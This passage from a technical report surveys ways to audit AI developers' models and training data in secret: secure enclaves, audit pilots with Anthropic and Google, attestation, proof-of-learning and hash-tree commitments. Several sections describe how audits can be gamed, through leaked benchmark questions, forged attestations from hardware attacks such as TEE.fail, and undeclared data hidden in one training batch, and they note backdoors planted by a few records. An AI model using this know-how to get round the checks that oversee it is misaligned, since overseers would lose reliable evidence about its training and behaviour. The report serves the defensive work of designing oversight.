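| BERT language model, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | Not tested |

The receipt takes 720 bytes per decision. An earlier system, Cerebro, used a type of commitment that would need 11 gigabytes for the language model.

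So the checks take little computing time, but the joint training is slow. Fine-tuning the language model on only 2,500 examples took 5.4 days. Large developers train on far more data, and they do it alone, on data they can see. Arc lets a developer train this way, but the developer must then supply a cryptographic proof that it trained the model correctly. *Show Me You Comply*, a later audit design, relies on zero-knowledge proofs throughout. The newer multi-party systems at LinkedIn and InfoJobs avoid the problem by calculating only fairness statistics.

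A commitment also can't recover lost data. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) notes that Cerebro can't conclusively hold a party to account if that party says it has lost its original data. Arc would identify the party, but the audit still couldn't go ahead. A bank that had deleted one record at a customer's request would fail the same check as a bank that was hiding something. Even a matching receipt doesn't mean the data was accurate when the bank committed to it.

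### OpenSAFELY and DataSHIELD

For years, health researchers have run approved code on records they can't see, mostly without advanced cryptography. OpenSAFELY, built by the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine during the COVID-19 pandemic, lets them analyse English family doctors' patient records. Researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data. The code then runs inside the data centres of the two largest record suppliers, TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), and only summary results leave.

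OpenSAFELY reports that by spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects and over 100 published outputs. One study, *The Use of Online Consultation Systems or Remote Consulting in England*, covered the records of 53 million people. Job requests in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* were numbered past 26,300 by June 2026. That suggests more than a hundred per project, although the figure includes OpenSAFELY's internal jobs.

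This volume is possible because OpenSAFELY approves the researcher and the project once, then lets the researcher run code repeatedly. Human checkers concentrate on the results that leave the system. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take under 30 minutes and that researchers get most results back within seven days. The core team had only a dozen trained checkers in 2023. In PySyft's basic workflow, by contrast, the developer reviews every program, which would be a heavy burden at a hundred programs per project.

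OpenSAFELY has also had a failure caused by splitting records between holders, described in its *Interim measure to ensure we exclude type 1 opt outs*. Patients can opt out of having their data used, but if a patient moved from a practice that used TPP to one that used EMIS and then opted out, the old record at TPP didn't show it. Even if each supplier correctly applied the opt-outs in its own records, a patient who had opted out could still be included.

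DataSHIELD is software for federated analysis across institutions, and *A Federated Database for Obesity Research* reports a growing number of studies that use it. A researcher sends a command to each institution's server, which runs only a fixed set of functions and returns summaries. The servers can also refuse summaries based on too few people. These restrictions save reviewers from reading new code but rule out many questions. Debugging is also difficult, according to *dsSynthetic*, because analysts can't look at the data that caused an error.

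Researchers have shown that, despite DataSHIELD's restrictions, a malicious analyst could reconstruct some individual records through an unusual series of permitted calculations. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* says that its authors know of no real attack of this kind. The servers log every analysis, so an institution could identify an attacker and cut off their access. This deters researchers who need the data for their careers, but it might not deter someone working for a rival AI company.

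These systems are good evidence that remote analysis can work at scale, but they depend on conditions that AI audits usually lack. NHS England, which runs England's health service, decides which OpenSAFELY projects go ahead. Government directions authorise the service, and family doctors' practices must let approved users run queries, as Millwood Surgery's *OpenSAFELY Privacy Notice* explains. Like the Census Bureau, the companies that store the records are rarely studied themselves, so they have little reason to refuse a question or alter the data. By contrast, an AI developer may approve the audit, hold the data and be the one audited.

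The safeguards in both health systems mainly protect patients from researchers and do little against a dishonest data holder. DataSHIELD relies on each institution's server to enforce the rules correctly. Medical records also have standard codes for many conditions, while two developers may store and label their training data differently.

OpenSAFELY publishes all the code that researchers run on patient data, which would be unwise for an auditor with a secret list of pathogen sequences or benchmark questions. But developers could copy OpenSAFELY's public log of activity by listing every question that auditors asked, the date, and whether the developer allowed it. This log would reveal little about the training data and would make it harder for developers to refuse awkward questions quietly.

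## Secure enclaves for audits in which both sides have secrets

Unlike OpenSAFELY's researchers, an AI auditor may have questions that need as much protection as the developer's data. Prompts that test whether a chatbot will help someone grow a pathogen, for example, show a reader what to ask. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a safety test with over 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons publishes half for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test.

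### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict with sets. Let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_D the information it requires from the auditor. P_A and R_A are the same sets for the auditor. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P_D ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ and P_A ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

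In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

An auditor may need the training data even when the audit is about the model. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many similar ones, and only someone who can search the data can check.

The developer wants to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting whatever it learns. The developer seldom needs to know the auditor's questions for their own sake, but the easiest way to be sure is to watch the auditor work, which reveals them.

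A developer that has seen an audit's questions can train its model on them, and the model will then score well without being any safer. This can also happen by accident if the developer logs the audit's prompts and includes the log in its next training run. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models.

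A developer can sometimes game an audit just by knowing its method. For example, if the auditor measures what share of harmful messages a filter catches, the developer can make the filter block nearly everything. The filter will score close to 100% but also block most harmless messages. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised official tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer would not need to detect tests, because it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout.

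Most outside auditors test a model through the developer's API, so every prompt passes through the developer's computers. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but auditors can't check whether they keep that promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Auditors also have little power to demand better terms, because the audits are voluntary and the developer can withdraw. PySyft's basic workflow doesn't protect the auditor's secrets either, because the developer reads the whole program before running it.

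Letting the developer see the test could improve an audit. After an outside group audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead give the auditor more information about the model. This would preserve the auditor's independence, though the auditor would spend some time rediscovering what the developer already knew. To answer the objection that nobody can judge the quality of a secret test, they suggest that an outside body could accredit auditors. Accreditation would help, but an accredited auditor can still write a bad question, and secrecy makes a bad question harder to catch.

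### How an enclave works

A secure enclave lets a computer take over most of the role of a trusted intermediary. Suppose an auditor has a secret list of pathogen sequences and a developer has training data that it won't show. In a scheme like the one Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, the audit would run like this:

1. One side starts a server whose processor supports enclaves. The processor creates a new encryption key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so anyone who copies the memory gets unreadable data.
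2. The software starts in layers: the firmware, then the operating system, then the audit software. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. The result, called a measurement, covers the whole stack.
3. The enclave creates a pair of keys for communication. It gives out the public key, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
4. Each side sends the enclave a random number and asks for an attestation. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the enclave's public key and the random number.
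5. Each side checks the report. If it is satisfied, it opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and uploads its files. The developer sends the training data, and the auditor sends the list.
6. Once both sides have approved the program, the enclave runs it.
7. The enclave sends the count to whichever side the two have agreed on, then shuts down. The processor destroys the memory key, and any data left in memory is unreadable.

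Each chip signs its reports with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The random number shows that the report is new, because an old report would contain a different one. Including the enclave's public key ties the encrypted channel to the software described in the report. Without that key, an operator could present a valid report from one machine and receive the files on another.

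A common way to build the measurement is to update a single value as each layer loads:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer)

Changing any layer changes its hash and every value after it, so nobody can replace the operating system and still get the expected result.

A measurement is useful only if someone can connect it to software they can inspect. Developers make this possible with reproducible builds, which ensure that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash. The auditor can compile the code or rely on someone else who has. One honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

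The server often needs two attestations, one from the main processor and one from the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the calculation for large models. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system in which the user's computer asks for both before it sends any text. The computer also compares the enclave's measurement with one the researchers published.

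### When the code is secret too

The two sides can agree on a short program by reading it. But a developer's code for running its model may contain trade secrets, and an auditor's scoring code may reveal the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. Even secret code consists mostly of ordinary operations from public software libraries, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The enclave can check that the hidden parts call only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. Each side then knows that the other's hidden code can't send its secrets out directly.

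The hidden code could still encode secrets in the result, so it matters who receives the result and in what form. If only the auditor receives it, the developer's code cannot use it to send the questions to the developer.

If the auditor's search list is hidden, the developer can't see whether the auditor is using it to find out where the training data came from. The developer then has to rely on limits on the number of searches and the form of the answers, or on a third party that checks the list beforehand.

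### What both sides still have to trust

The first requirement is an honest and careful chip manufacturer. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer certifies a key that it shouldn't, an attestation proves nothing. Some of the lowest-level software on the chip is also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Trask, Messing and colleagues point out that this software is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use against one auditor. They say the resulting protection is strong as long as the manufacturer and the cloud company don't conspire.

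The software inside the enclave also has to be sound, since an attestation only identifies it. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review an enclave system it had built to run AI on WhatsApp messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, including eight serious ones that might have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run other code without changing the measurement. An AI auditor would need the same kind of review before uploading a secret test, and few auditors could do one themselves.

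The connection to an enclave can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. The attestation correctly identified the software but not the server's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Meta's WhatsApp system was among those affected.

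Finally, whoever starts the server can turn it off. A developer that hosts the enclave can therefore stop an audit it doesn't like, though shutting down the server doesn't let it read the auditor's questions. But the auditor would see that the audit didn't finish and could report it.

### What GPU support changed

The first enclaves protected only small amounts of memory on ordinary processors, enough for a password but not for a large AI model. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that protecting the link between processor and GPU slows a language model with 8 billion weights by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion weights hardly at all.

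Companies now use secure enclaves for commercial services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt it allows. Google Cloud says it uses enclaves on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices. So by 2026 an auditor can test a fairly large model in an enclave without a great loss of speed.

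The largest models are still a problem because they don't fit on one GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need 25 of these GPUs just to store them, so the enclave has to cover many machines and the connections between them. OpenMined warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model, and in 2026 Trask, Messing and colleagues still listed large clusters as future work.

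A search of training data is easier in this respect, because it needs no GPU and can read the data piece by piece. Language models process text in small units called tokens, which average about four characters, so a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up some 60 terabytes. A program that reads one gigabyte per second would finish in about 17 hours. Getting both sides to agree to such an audit is a bigger obstacle than the computing.

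### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

OpenMined first tried this with two real organisations in 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, acted as the auditor, and Anthropic was the developer. Both used public substitutes for their secrets. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

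*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the evaluation worked. Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, which held its asset (the model or the test questions) and a mock version. The enclave was a third server, an H100 machine in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher looked at the mock assets, wrote the test code and submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use the real ones. Staff on both sides read the code and could check the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. After both sides approved, their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted channels. The enclave ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

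Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this was spent moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the result, so human work took up about 96% of the time. Beers and Toner say that running the evaluation took under two hours, which is consistent with OpenMined's much more precise figure.

The 28 minutes are a lower bound for a real audit. They exclude setting up the servers and changing each organisation's firewall to let the others connect. The test was also very small, and nothing was at stake for anyone involved. Lawyers and security staff would take far longer over a frontier model and a classified set of questions. Participants said they saw too much technical detail and would prefer something like the lock icon that browsers show for secure websites. That would save time, but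 an auditor who doubts the developer may well want the detail.

The pilot only partly protected the test and the model. Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the questions, and the auditor could see the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) but not its weights. Revealing the architecture didn't matter for GPT-2, because it was already public. But Bucknall and colleagues point out in their criticism of the pilot that developers now often treat their models' architectures as trade secrets.

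### The Google pilots

In 2026, two auditors used the same approach to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with questions that were really secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI decrypted and graded the model's answers itself, so Google didn't see them either.

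This improves on the 2024 trial because both sides put in assets they cared about. The pilots show that such an audit is possible, but *Double Blind Evals* describes the set-up without giving scores, so readers can learn little about the model's safety.

Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that the protection was also weaker than the design called for. The plan was to build the model's code from public libraries so that the enclave could check any hidden parts. This proved too much engineering work, so some of Google's code ran without anyone outside Google inspecting it. AVERI knew this and went ahead. The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because they include private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

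Google was therefore the developer under audit, the owner of the data centre, the author of the uninspected code and the verifier of the attestation. AVERI relied on Google in all four roles to keep the test questions secret from Google itself. The enclave still gave AVERI more protection than a promise not to keep logs, because an engineer could break that promise by forgetting to turn off a setting, whereas reading an enclave's memory takes a deliberate attack. The pilots are good evidence that enclaves can prevent accidental leaks of test questions, but much weaker evidence that they can stop a developer that sets out to cheat.

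Like the 2024 pilot, they tested a model's behaviour. An auditor could use the same arrangement to run a secret search list against a developer's training data, but none of the three trials did so.

### Attestable Audits

An audit in an enclave shows how one copy of a model performed on one day, but the developer could then offer customers a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that connects the audited model to the one people use. The protocol has three stages, each in a new enclave.

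The first stage is optional and deals with models that are too big for the audit enclave. The developer uploads the full model M. The enclave quantises it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, to produce a smaller model M_q. It then signs a statement with the hashes of both:

A(M → M_q)

This shows that M_q really came from M, without revealing either.

In the second stage, the developer uploads M_q and the auditor uploads its code and questions, which it has already agreed with a regulator. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox so that neither side's files can interfere with the measurements. It publishes a single result R and a signed statement that ties R to the model and the test:

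A(M_q, test → R)

Both statements go into a public log. Anyone can read the hashes and the result, but not the weights or the questions.

The third stage happens whenever someone uses the model. The developer loads the model into an enclave, which hashes it and checks the hash against the log. If the hash doesn't match, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, the user sends an encrypted prompt and gets a reply with a signed statement that identifies the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result. A user who receives a dangerous answer can show it to a regulator with the signed statement as proof that the audited model produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of record in court after an accident.

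The link holds only for users whose prompts go to such an enclave and whose software checks the statement. A developer could run the audited model for some customers and an unaudited one for everyone else. Every update to the model also changes its hash, so a developer that updates weekly would need a new audit every week. Requiring new audits is a strength, since an update can undo a safety measure, but it makes the cost of each audit more important.

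Schnabl and colleagues measured that cost with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions; XSum, which asks for short summaries; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. Their enclave, on Amazon's cloud, had no GPU, so they quantised the model to 4 bits per weight. They compared the enclave with ordinary machines running the same 4-bit version and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

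| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper says that its prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary four-core processor, which costs $2.61 against the GPU's $0.12. The enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU, and little of it from the enclave protection itself, which slowed the four-core machine by only about 10%. The cost per token doubled mainly because the enclave needed a bigger machine to provide the same four cores.

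Time is a bigger difficulty than money. An audit with 12,000 prompts of 200 tokens each would use 2.4 million tokens. At the speeds in the table, the enclave would take 15 days and cost about $140, while the GPU would take under three and a half hours and cost about $3. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU enclave to reduce the overhead to about five times. The figures in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggest that it could be much lower.

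The quantised model also differs slightly from the full version. It got 51.4% of the exam questions right, compared with 58.9% for the full version, though part of that gap may come from other differences in the set-up. The toxicity rates were nearly the same, at 12 and 13 replies out of 500. A developer that audits the small version and deploys the full one can prove that the small version came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike on the question the auditor cares about. An enclave that can hold the full model avoids this problem.

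### Attacks on server enclaves

Researchers have shown that memory encryption on widely used Intel and AMD servers does not keep out an attacker with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues had argued months earlier that memory encryption would stop even such an attacker.

Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* reports that the first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, broke enclaves from both Intel and AMD. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed Battering RAM, says the hardware for that attack cost less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek notes that both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

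TEE.fail removed that limit in October 2025, since it works on newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false attestation that passes every check. The researchers also used the keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, so that an AI program could appear to run in an enclave while running outside one.

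More attacks followed in 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed that a protected machine could be using out-of-date memory without detecting it, and forged attestations on Intel's newer enclaves. Other attacks needed no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, the Fabricked attack succeeded every time, giving a malicious cloud operator full access to protected memory on AMD servers and letting it forge attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on AMD servers with much the same effect, and *SKYFALL* describes one that leaks data from protected AMD machines.

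| Attack | Published | What the attacker controls | Guarantee it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, WireTap | 2025 | The physical machine | Secrecy of the enclave's data (Intel, AMD) |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | The physical machine | Secrecy of the data and truth of the attestation (Intel, AMD, NVIDIA) |
| Fabricked, Mior | 2026 | The host's software | Secrecy of the data and truth of the attestation (AMD) |
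| DDRop | 2026 | The physical machine | Up-to-date memory (Intel, AMD) and truth of the attestation (Intel) |
| SKYFALL | 2026 | The host's software | Secrecy of the data (AMD) |

Intel and AMD responded to the physical attacks of 2025 with advisories. Both consider physical access to be outside what their enclaves protect against, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that fixing TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, so a software update would not be enough. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* attributes the weakness to manufacturers giving up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. That trade-off is sensible for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider and worries mainly about hackers, but it suits an audit much less well.

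Software flaws are easier to deal with because manufacturers can often correct them. An attestation includes the version of the processor's low-level software, so an auditor can refuse any machine that lacks the latest corrections. This doesn't protect audits completed before a flaw was corrected. If researchers publish an attack in September, an attestation from the previous March may have come from a machine that its operator already knew how to break.

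### Who should hold the machine

A developer under audit has an obvious reason to attack the enclave, whereas a cloud company usually has little reason to attack a customer. If the server is in the developer's own building, the developer also has the opportunity. With an attack like TEE.fail, it could read the auditor's questions. It could also run a different program and send the auditor any number it liked, along with a false attestation bearing a valid signature from a genuine chip.

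An attestation from a machine that the developer holds is therefore weaker evidence than one from a machine that a third party holds. The third party should have no stake in the result and should keep the server in a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* notes that servers there are harder to attack physically. The enclave in the 2024 pilot was in Microsoft's cloud, which neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled, but the Google pilots used the developer's own cloud.

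An attestation doesn't show where a server is, so the auditor can't use it to check who holds the machine. A developer with an extracted key could make a computer on its own premises look like the one in the third party's data centre. Someone has to establish the location by other means, such as visiting the data centre and recording the chip's identity.

Developers have their own reason to object to this arrangement, since a third party that holds the server could use the same attacks to steal the weights or the training data. A developer whose model is worth billions of dollars may accept an enclave only in its own building, where the auditor should trust the enclave least.

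Both sides could guard the machine together by locking it in a cage that opens only with both sides' keys, filming it throughout the audit and sealing the case. This would protect against physical attacks but not against attacks like Fabricked, so the two sides would also have to control the server's host software together. Joint control brings back some of the inconvenience of on-site access, but neither side has to see the other's data. They also don't have to trust the machine's custodian as much as an intermediary who reads everything, because the custodian could learn the secrets only by breaking into the enclave, which the cameras might record.

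Such precautions would be excessive for many audits. In OpenMined's simplest setup, a developer can cheat by typing in a different number. With an enclave in its own building, it would have to carry out a technical attack, probably with the help of several employees, any of whom might later reveal it. That may be enough to deter cheating in a routine check of a recommender system. It is much less reassuring when the developer could lose permission to release a model, because it already employs engineers who could carry out the attack.

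## Checking that the audited data is the data used in training

A secure enclave can show that the auditor's program ran as agreed on the file the developer loaded, but not that the developer trained its model on that file. Someone might have cleaned the file before the audit, left out a folder by mistake or loaded the data for a different model. In any of these cases, the privacy techniques would still work and the auditor's count would be accurate for the loaded file, but it could be wrong for the data used in training.

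To prove that the audited data is the data used in training, the developer has to fix the dataset at a known time and then show that training on it, and on nothing else, produced the model. Testing the finished model would not be enough. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) explains that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was in the training data.

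### Commitments and hash trees

A developer can commit to a dataset with a single hash, but an auditor would then need the whole dataset to check any part of it. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, avoids this. For a dataset of four records, A to D, the developer calculates seven hashes:

a = hash(A), b = hash(B), c = hash(C), d = hash(D)

ab = hash(a, b), cd = hash(c, d)

root = hash(ab, cd)

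The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that C was in the dataset, it gives the auditor C, d and ab. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and checks that the answer equals the root. A, B and D stay private as long as the developer added a secret random string to each record before hashing it. For a dataset with a billion records, each proof needs only 30 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

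The tree can show that a record is present, but to show that one is absent, the auditor's program has to read the whole dataset and recalculate the root.

A developer should commit to its dataset before training, because if it first commits in the week of the audit, it can remove problematic data beforehand. After committing, the developer can't change the committed data without detection, but the commitment doesn't prove that it trained on this data and nothing else. The developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another, or add extra files during training. It could also commit to several datasets and later present the most convenient one, unless it has to register each training run in advance. An early commitment still makes cheating harder to plan, because the developer has to decide what to hide before it knows what auditors will ask.

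### Repeating parts of a training run

Training is a long series of steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of documents, measures how badly the model predicts them, and adjusts the weights:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error on this batch grows fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. The new weights depend only on the old weights, the batch, the settings, and some running values the program keeps. Anyone who has these can rerun step 50,000 without rerunning the 49,999 steps before it.

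A training transcript is a record of the data order, the settings and the saved checkpoints. An auditor can use it like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The steps between two checkpoints form a segment.
2. The developer builds a hash tree over all the segments, including their batches and checkpoints, and publishes the root.
3. The auditor picks segments at random.
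4. For each one, the developer reveals the starting checkpoint, the batches and the final checkpoint, and the auditor checks them against the root.
5. The auditor trains from the starting checkpoint on those batches and compares the result with the final checkpoint.

If the developer used other documents in that segment, the results won't match. The random choice has to come after the commitment, because a developer that knew which segments the auditor would check could be honest in only those. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects the segments using a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger.

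*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of check, partly to settle disputes over stolen models, since a thief has the final weights but not the history that led to them. Jia and colleagues measured how far an honest repetition ends up from the original, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two separately trained models. For an image classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave an error of about 0.96, even with the same starting weights and data order, because tiny differences caused by the hardware had built up. An auditor therefore has to check short segments and allow a small error in each.

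For private data, Jia and colleagues let the developer publish only signatures of the training records and reveal the records when an auditor asks. The auditor may still see most of the dataset if the model trains on it many times, as image classifiers often do. With the 200 passes used in these experiments, an auditor who checks a random 1% of each pass will eventually see about 87% of the dataset. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so the same check would reveal a few percent at most.

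The original method saved effort by checking only the largest weight changes in each pass, where forgeries were most likely to show. Later researchers built false transcripts that passed this check and took less computation to produce than honest training. For example, a forger could choose starting weights close to the final ones and claim they were random, or design training records that push the weights in a chosen direction.

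Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the method to audits of training data. This is a harder problem, because a thief wants to spend less than the original training cost, while a developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to spend more. Their main defence is to let the data determine its own order. The developer hashes every record and combines the hashes with a random number of its choice:

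seed = hash(hash(record 1), hash(record 2), …, random number)

A public algorithm turns this seed into the starting weights and the order of the records. Changing even one record produces a completely different order, so a developer that has trained on one dataset can't feasibly find another whose prescribed order fits the same checkpoints. It also can't easily design records to steer the weights toward particular values, because it has to fix the records before it knows what the weights will be.

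This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it. This gap is serious because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and to act as agents. It probably matters less for the pathogen question, because models learn most of their facts from text used earlier in training.

### How many segments to check

Suppose 1% of the segments in a transcript are false. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that 300 checks all miss the false ones is

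0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The result depends heavily on the share of false segments:

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. If a run has 30,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 1% of it, so auditing a run that cost $100 million would take about $1 million of computing. Storage is a bigger burden. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up at least two terabytes, so 30,000 of them would need at least 60 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing the segments to check after each pass through the data and letting the trainer delete the other checkpoints. The trainer must not be able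 to tell when the last draw is over, or it could cheat from then on.

Random checks are least likely to catch a small amount of undeclared data in one place. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that a few records can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, a single batch held 491,520 tokens, enough for several hundred short documents. A developer could put all its undeclared pathogen papers into one such batch. If the training run were divided into 30,000 segments, checking 300 at random would have a 1% chance of finding that batch.

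In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tried to improve these odds for clients who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Their auditor concentrates on steps where the reported error or the size of the weight change looks unusual. When the company secretly used four times the agreed learning rate in five steps, the audit took 49% less time than purely random checks with the same chance of including a false step. With ten such steps, it took 67% less. Five skipped steps didn't stand out, and the audit took 38% longer than random checks. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the false steps to decide how many checks each audit needed, which a real auditor couldn't do. The company also reports the figures that guide the search, so it can make a false step look ordinary.

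### Why an honest repetition may not match

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the format can't store −65,503, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. In another of these examples, the same short calculation gave 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another.

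If an auditor accepts small differences, a dishonest developer could shift the weights slightly in every segment, stay within the limit each time, and end up with a noticeably different model. Much of the recent work therefore aims for repetitions that match exactly.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training results exactly across three types of GPU. The developer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results, and records its rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, instead use RepOps, a library of operations described in *Verde* (2025), to make every machine do the arithmetic in the same order.

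| Work | How it gets an exact match | Tested on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | The auditor follows recorded rounding decisions | Models with 23 million and 117 million weights | The record takes a lot of storage |
| Xia and colleagues | Both sides use fixed settings on the same type of chip | 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights | Training a 7-billion-weight model took 13 to 50% longer |
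| Badash and colleagues | An ordinary processor imitates the GPU | Matrix multiplication on three NVIDIA chip designs | It doesn't yet cover a whole training step |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Every supported machine adds in the same order | Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights | The fixed order makes some operations slower |

Gensyn published Open-1B's training data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat a step on a single GPU or an Apple computer. Volunteers can divide the steps among themselves and check every one, including any with a bad batch. This works because everything is public, but a developer with secret data could use the same arithmetic to let a trusted inspector repeat parts of the run without owning the developer's hardware.

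### Tests that need no retraining

An auditor can also look for traces of the data in the checkpoints. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It falls when the model trains on that text and then drifts back up as the model partly forgets it. Choi and colleagues compare the loss on a record with the average loss on text the model has never seen:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the record

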